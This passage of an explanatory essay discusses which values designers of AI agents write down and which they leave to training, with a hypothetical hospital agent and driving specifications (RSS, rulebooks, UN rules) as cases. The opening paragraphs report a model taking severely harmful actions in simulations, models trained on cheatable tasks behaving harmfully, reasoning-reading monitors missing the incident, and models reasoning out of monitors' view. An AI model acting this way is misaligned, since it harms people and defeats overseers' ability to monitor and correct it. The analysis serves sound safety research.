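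Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It considers a repeat unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack a computer and extra safeguards are in place. When researchers deliberately recreated the conditions in a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. All three models first said, correctly this time, that the exercise was a simulation, so these figures may overstate what they would do in reality.

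An Anthropic test bears on using a model as a judge. The tested monitors read a model's written reasoning and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

Training may have contributed. During reinforcement learning, models practise on thousands of automatically scored tasks, some of which reward cheating by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately trained a model on 80 real practice tasks that were open to cheating. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores, and in simulations it took potentially harmful actions to succeed. Before this training, it did not misbehave to the same degree,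 and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

The rewards in such tasks are proxy objectives that act as a second specification, which can contradict the written one. Anthropic had found faults in more than 10% of its practice tasks during a review that spring. A company can therefore publish an excellent account of its model's values while training the model on rewards that teach it something else.

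Anthropic responded partly by writing more down. Its new guidance for testers requires every prompt to state which targets and actions are in scope. It also recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" over a claim that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if the claim turns out to be false. Under a similar rule in OpenAI's October Spec, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.

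### Which parts designers can leave to training

Learned judgement is most useful for values that are easy to agree on but hard to formalise, such as the rule against lying to nurses. A current model can recognise that an invented discharge deadline is a lie without anyone having to extract the agent's beliefs or define deception in logic. In the same way, it can judge which referrals sound urgent, or notice that a patient has agreed to go home only because staff kept asking. The model will make mistakes, but people can review a sample of its decisions and reverse most of the bad ones. Writing thousands of clauses for such cases would probably add little.

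The limits of the agent's authority, however, depend on the particular hospital. The agent cannot learn from reading about ethics whether it may book beds at the hospital next door, or whose approval it needs to close a ward. When information of this kind was missing, Claude Opus 4.7 made a convenient assumption, and it did better when it had evidence about authorisation. Designers can specify these limits in a few lines.

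Prohibitions on catastrophic harm, and people's power to stop the system, also need more than learned judgement. A misbehaviour rate of 1% is much better than 22%, but the most lenient industrial standard that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found for an accident killing 1,000 people is one in a million a year. Testing alone can't easily establish a rate that low. Writing the prohibition into the model's instructions isn't enough either, because a model that reasons its way around a value can do the same with a written rule. Something outside the model has to enforce these limits, such as a restriction on which systems it can reach or a monitor that blocks actions whatever reasons the model gives for them.

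A trained model will also give an answer, probably a thoughtful one, about who should get the last intensive-care bed, but that doesn't give it the right to decide. If 1,000 hospitals used the same model and its answers slightly favored younger patients, that bias would become policy at all of them without anyone having voted for it. Better training could make the model's reasoning more consistent without making the policy more legitimate. The hospital can use the model to explain the options and predict their effects, but people with the authority to set the rule should choose it and write it down.

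How much to delegate also depends on whether evidence about today's models will apply to later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned. evhub would find it hard to choose between trusting the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a typical human, but remains very worried about future systems. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on the state of alignment research, describes the tools for controlling how models generalise as very crude. It gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

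Lindsey raises a more immediate concern, that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A later model might therefore understand patients better than today's models do, but should still be given less discretion if the hospital's staff could no longer tell how it reached its decisions.

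## Proposed criteria for where to draw the boundary

A hospital that leaves everyday judgements to a trained model still has to choose which rules to write down. Researchers have suggested separate criteria for this, often while arguing about something else, but nobody has proposed a complete test. The criteria also don't all lead to the same choice of rules.

### Eight criteria

- *Enough to prevent catastrophe.* A system that meets the specification is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis asks for this much and no more.
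- *Few enough to agree on.* People and the system can reach agreement on every item at an affordable cost. Nayebi favours short lists for this reason, since his lower bound on the cost of agreement grows with the number of values.
- *Capable of being fully satisfied.* The system can reach a point where doing more earns nothing, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want bounded specifications.
- *Checkable.* Someone can show, with a proof or a reliable bound, that the system complies. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, ask for something looser, that each value have a standard outside people's approval, as forecasting scores do for accuracy.
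- *Limited to the system's task.* The specification covers the values that the system's work affects and no others. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specialised service can often use a narrow definition of safety, while a general assistant may need a broad definition of harm.
- *Decided by a legitimate authority.* Whoever chooses a rule has the right to choose it for the people it affects. This is one of the four challenges in *Acceptable Misalignment*.
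- *Leaving only acceptable residual risk.* The harm that could still happen is limited, somebody can justify it to the people exposed to it, and the judgement stays open to revision. This criterion is the main proposal of *Acceptable Misalignment*.
- *Covering whatever people cannot correct later.* Designers write down now any rule whose absence they could not repair afterwards. None of these works proposes this as a criterion. It is an inference from the way some of them rank risks.

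*Acceptable Misalignment* argues that some misalignment will occur whatever designers do, and illustrates its criterion with a playground. Children will fall on even the best-built playground, but the builder can keep the climbing frame low and put something soft underneath. The residual risk is what remains after such precautions. Whether it is limited depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it could hurt, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible.

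A small risk can still be unjustified if it all falls on one group. Majority acceptance doesn't settle whether a risk is justified, because the people affected may lack information or have no alternative. The judgement must stay open to revision because conditions change. For example, children have burned themselves on playground equipment in hotter summers.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that residual risk is acceptable, but does not fully specify how to judge this. *Acceptable Misalignment* gives conditions for this judgement but no numerical threshold, so two developers could both claim to meet them while accepting very different levels of risk. Its proposal is for robots that keep learning, and it leaves open what would change for systems based on language models.

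*Trustworthy Agentic AI* sorts uses of AI agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure, and puts health care in the top tier, where failure can cause irreversible harm. *Acceptable Misalignment* holds that a low probability does not make an irreversible harm acceptable. Both use reversibility to decide how many safeguards a system needs. We can infer that reversibility also matters for deciding what to specify, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method of repairing a poor objective works only while people can still change it. Managers can add a missing rule next month if its absence merely lengthens some queues, but they may never be able to add it if its absence lets the agent disable its off switch.

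### Six rules for the hospital's agent

Several criteria apply to a whole list of rules, so the table turns each into a question about a single rule. A "yes" counts in favour of writing the rule down, except in the row on who should decide. The answers are illustrative judgements about an imaginary hospital.

| Question | Keep the off switch working | Cause no deaths | Do not deceive staff | Respect refused treatment | Rank patients for the last bed | Weigh longer life against comfort |
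|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help prevent a catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Would nearly everyone accept it? | Yes | Yes, until someone defines "cause" | Yes | Yes, for adults able to decide | No | No |
| Can the agent fully satisfy it? | Yes | Only with a risk threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone picks a ranking | No |
| Can people check it? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, once someone picks a ranking | No |
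| Does the agent's task raise it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Who should decide it? | Managers and regulators | Lawmakers and regulators | Managers and lawmakers | The patient | A public body or ethics committee | The patient, or a public body for budgets |
| Would omitting it leave an unacceptable risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent fills the bed | Yes, if the agent sets the balance |
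| Would a mistake be hard to undo? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | For the patient, but not for the rule | For the patient, but not for the rule |

Only the off switch passes every test. The rule against causing deaths does best on preventing catastrophe, but it can't be absolute, because any division of the budget puts some patient at slightly more risk. The agent can follow the rule if the rule allows a small, specified risk, but someone with the authority to set that limit has to specify it.

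People agree on the rule against deception but can't fully check whether a system follows it. Kazeev and Phan explain why dropping the rule would still be a mistake. A system scored only on outcomes may lie to patients for their own good if it learns that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes them more likely to keep to it. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit that no good outcome can override. They would test a model's honesty by rewording questions in misleading ways and checking whether its stated confidence still matches its internal probabilities.

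That test would catch false confidence but not every lie. The hospital can also check directly for false deadlines by requiring every discharge deadline the agent mentions to match an entry in the schedule. It can leave the rest to training and to staff who review samples of the agent's messages. If a broad rule is hard to check, that is therefore a reason to add a narrower rule alongside it rather than to have no rule.

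Respecting a patient's refusal of treatment has nothing to do with humanity's survival, so a specification limited to catastrophes would omit it. This rule does well on almost every other test, and including it has few drawbacks. However, it can conflict with the rule against causing deaths if a patient refuses a transfusion that would save her life. The designers can avoid the conflict by defining "cause" to exclude deaths that follow a refusal, or they can rank one rule above the other.

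The criteria conflict most over who should get the last bed. A ranking is easy to check but hard to agree on. Designers who cared mainly about checking might choose "first to arrive" because arrival times are in the database, but that has no bearing on whether the rule is fair.

A rule can be reversible even when its outcomes are not. The hospital can replace its ranking next month, but it cannot reverse the death of a patient who did not get a bed. If the criterion covers every irreversible outcome, it covers almost everything a hospital does, and the designers would have to settle every medical dispute in advance. It is more useful to separate rules that protect people's power to make changes from decisions where only the outcome is irreversible. Those rules must be in place from the start, and the agent must be unable to alter them. A person with authority must make those decisions before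 the agent acts, but can do so with a provisional rule or one case at a time.

Designers usually think of lengthening the specification to fit the task, but *Acceptable Misalignment* suggests that they can also narrow the task. In its scheme, a group of experts on the setting may approve a system, reject it, or require changes first, including limits on the conditions of its use. The hospital could let the agent report each patient's prognosis and leave the choice to a doctor.

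Weighing longer life against comfort does worst of the six, because patients want different things and no score marks the right balance. For an individual's care, the designers can instead write a rule about who decides, such as "follow the patient's recorded choice", which the agent can satisfy and others can check. That rule doesn't help when the hospital divides money between surgery and its hospice, because no single patient can make that decision.

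### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Self-driving cars are a good test of these criteria because engineers have written partial specifications for them and regulators have had to decide how to handle the gaps. The best-known specification is mostly about keeping cars out of situations where they must choose whom to spare in a crash, the choice that respondents considered in the Moral Machine survey.

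Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at the company Mobileye. They begin by giving up on absolute safety. A car in the middle lane of a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it, and the only way to avoid being there is to stay in the car park. RSS therefore requires that a car never *cause* an accident. It turns the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they might harm others, into five rules:

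1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Each rule then gets a mathematical form. For the first, suppose a car at speed v_r follows another at speed v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, at a_max,brake. The rear car keeps accelerating at a_max,accel for its response time ρ, then brakes at only a_min,brake. The smallest safe gap is

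d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake))

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h. The rear car takes one second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². The safe gap is 25 + 1 + 91.1 − 39.1, or about 78 metres, though this figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

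| Change to the assumptions | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 78 m |
| The rear car responds in half a second | 58 m |
| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 65 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², as on a wet road | 108 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 117 m |

When the gap is too small, the rear car must brake at a_min,brake or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. If everyone obeyed all the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

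RSS does well on checking and on being fully satisfiable, since a gap of 78 metres is enough and 90 is no better. Without a proof, safety would have to be shown by test driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles to show a rate of one fatal accident in a billion hours, and those miles would have to be driven again whenever the planning software changed. Their proofs avoid this test driving for the car's decisions, but its sensors still need testing.

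They also require a specification to be *useful*, which is missing from the eight criteria. A car could interpret "be careful" as changing lanes only when no other driver has to react, which would be safe but would block traffic. Nayebi's low-impact objective runs a similar risk, because almost any useful change to a hospital affects something else. Even if every rule in the table passed its tests, the rules together could leave the agent unable to do its job.

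RSS leaves out comfort, much of traffic law and the choice between victims when a crash is unavoidable. It also doesn't set values for its parameters, such as how hard other cars can brake. A high value covers more real emergencies but makes the car so cautious that it disrupts traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, with different ones for rain or ice if necessary.

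*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, calls the model widely adopted and describes its distances as intentionally conservative. But *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites evidence that parameter values fixed at the design stage are either unsafe or too cautious, because braking and road friction vary so much. It instead adapts the safety margins to the conditions.

RSS's definition of blame is also open to dispute. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS may hold a driver responsible for departing from the prescribed response even when doing so helped other road users. So even a specification built almost entirely from physics includes assumptions about who is at fault.

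### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a broader kind of specification, which they used for nuTonomy's cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a priority ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly than x does.

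In one of their examples, an obstacle partly blocks the road and the car has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the lane line? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle first and taking a short path last. It puts staying in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle in between, without ranking one above the other. So path a is the worst, and c is better than d because c is shorter. But b is neither better nor worse than c. The car takes b if somebody ranks lane keeping above clearance, and c if they rank clearance higher.

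A rulebook always permits at least one option, whereas the bans with a threshold that D'Alessandro discusses can rule out every option. If a car can't avoid hitting someone, it can still minimise the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which is Censi and colleagues' example of a harm measure.

How rules are ranked can matter more than the rules themselves. In one experiment, the planner received input indicating that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving towards the car, so it couldn't avoid a crash. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, crashing at a higher speed but avoiding fault. Censi and colleagues present this second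 ranking as capturing RSS.

They estimated that their cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rules as minor as not scaring farm animals. These would fall into about a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. They wanted national or global regulation to settle the important priorities after public debate, and manufacturers to settle the rest.

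Censi and colleagues prove that ranking two previously unranked rules, or adding a new rule at the bottom, never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already had. A legislature could therefore fix the top rules and let others fill in the details. But a new rule near the top can reverse existing preferences, which is a reason to include the most important rules from the start.

Later work makes rulebooks easier to satisfy. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a risk measure, q, and an acceptable level, γ. The agent compares policies only by their excess risk, max(0, q − γ). Suppose the hospital accepts a yearly risk of one in 10,000 that the agent causes a death. Two policies with risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in 10,000 then tie on this rule, and the agent chooses the one with shorter waits. A policy with a risk of 3 in 10,000 ranks below both, however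 short its waits. If no policy meets the limit, the agent chooses the one with the lowest risk.

A limit on risk repairs the rule against causing deaths. It also eases the doubt about strict priorities in Nayebi's design, because an agent that meets the limit on one rule moves on to the next. However, someone has to choose how to measure risk as well as where to set the limit. A plan that certainly causes one death and a plan with a 1% chance of causing 100 deaths both cause one death on average. But if the measure is the average over the worst 1% of cases, the second plan scores 100 times worse.

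The wording of a single rule can also change the result. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, formalised 19 driving rules and found that the rules agreed well with human judgements of driving. They point out that a rule on keeping clear of other vehicles can count either the worst violation or the total. Suppose one car comes 60 centimetres too close once, and another comes 20 centimetres too close five times. The second car does better if the rule counts the worst violation (20 centimetres against 60), but worse if it counts the total (100 against 60).

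Unranked pairs of rules need care outside driving. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of two rules that neither outrank nor equal each other. Censi and colleagues leave some rules unranked so that developers are free to choose details "that we do not care about". At the hospital, two rules could instead be unranked because people care a great deal and can't agree, and the formalism represents both cases the same way.

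A planner also fills the gap. Wongpiromsarn's method begins by putting every rule in a single order, and nuTonomy's developers resolved the ambiguities before the car drove. A hospital would need an extra instruction to pass disputed choices to staff, which is possible when staff have minutes to decide, but a car about to crash has to use the order its developers chose.

### Who sets the standards for cars

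IEEE, a professional body that writes engineering standards, has taken up part of this work for self-driving cars. Its 2022 standard specifies what a car's safety model must assume about other road users. A May 2026 amendment covers more scenarios and road users, according to IEEE (2026). An April 2025 guide describes ways to find suitable values for the assumptions. IEEE warns on the working group's page that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

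The United Nations took a broader approach in June 2026, when its forum on vehicle regulation adopted two regulations on automated driving. UN News (2026) reported that Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported them. The draft required a system to be free from "unreasonable safety risk" and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft took about ten years and sets no single performance figure. Manufacturers must instead present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

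The UN rules have a stronger claim to authority than RSS or a company's rulebook because governments adopted them. But the word "unreasonable" leaves much of the judgement about acceptable risk to whoever assesses the safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework. That fits the demand in *Acceptable Misalignment* that judgements of risk stay modifiable.

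### Narrow lists and broad lists

*Acceptable Misalignment* describes a choice between a narrow set of values, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and a broad set, whose values may conflict. Driving has examples of both.

The UN standard is about as narrow as a list can be, yet it needs a great deal of explanation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, officials have been preparing a guidance document that sets the text of the rules beside explanations and examples. "Do not harm patients" would need the same kind of guidance, and whoever writes such guidance decides much of what the rule means.

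A longer list of rules makes the meaning clearer but creates more possible conflicts. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs, and 200 rules form 19,900. Most pairs will never conflict, but someone has to find those that do. Sorting 200 rules into twelve ranked groups of roughly equal size settles which rule takes priority in all but about 1,600 pairs, which helps explain why Censi and colleagues rank groups.

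RSS's rules are carefully chosen to avoid conflicts. Each nearby car limits how fast the RSS car may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies all the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how easily an extra rule could create a conflict. If a sensible-looking rule told drivers to speed up slightly when someone approached fast from behind, a driver who also had a car braking in front would have to accelerate and brake at once. A designer who adds a seemingly harmless rule to the hospital's list could create a similar conflict.

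Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to pursue competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to leave most other values to local choice. Even these four values can conflict. For example, a law may require a system to leave out true information, as the European right to be forgotten does. In that case, they would have the system comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission. If a law requires false statements, they see no way to satisfy every limit, and the developer must obey or leave the market.

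Proposals that set limits usually fall back on refusal, since a system that declines a request breaks none of those limits. That works for a chatbot, but a self-driving car already on the motorway can't decline to drive, and a hospital can bar its agent from choosing a patient only if someone else is there to choose.

Designers can combine the two kinds of list. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example, a self-driving car follows a full rulebook in situations its designers have modelled, and a backup system enforces a smaller set of safety rules everywhere else. The hospital's agent could likewise follow detailed rules on an ordinary day. In an epidemic or a power failure, it would fall back on a few rules, such as obeying the off switch, and hand control of the beds to the staff. The agent would have to recognise when to switch, so Dalrymple and colleagues also call for monitors that check the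 world model's assumptions while the system runs.
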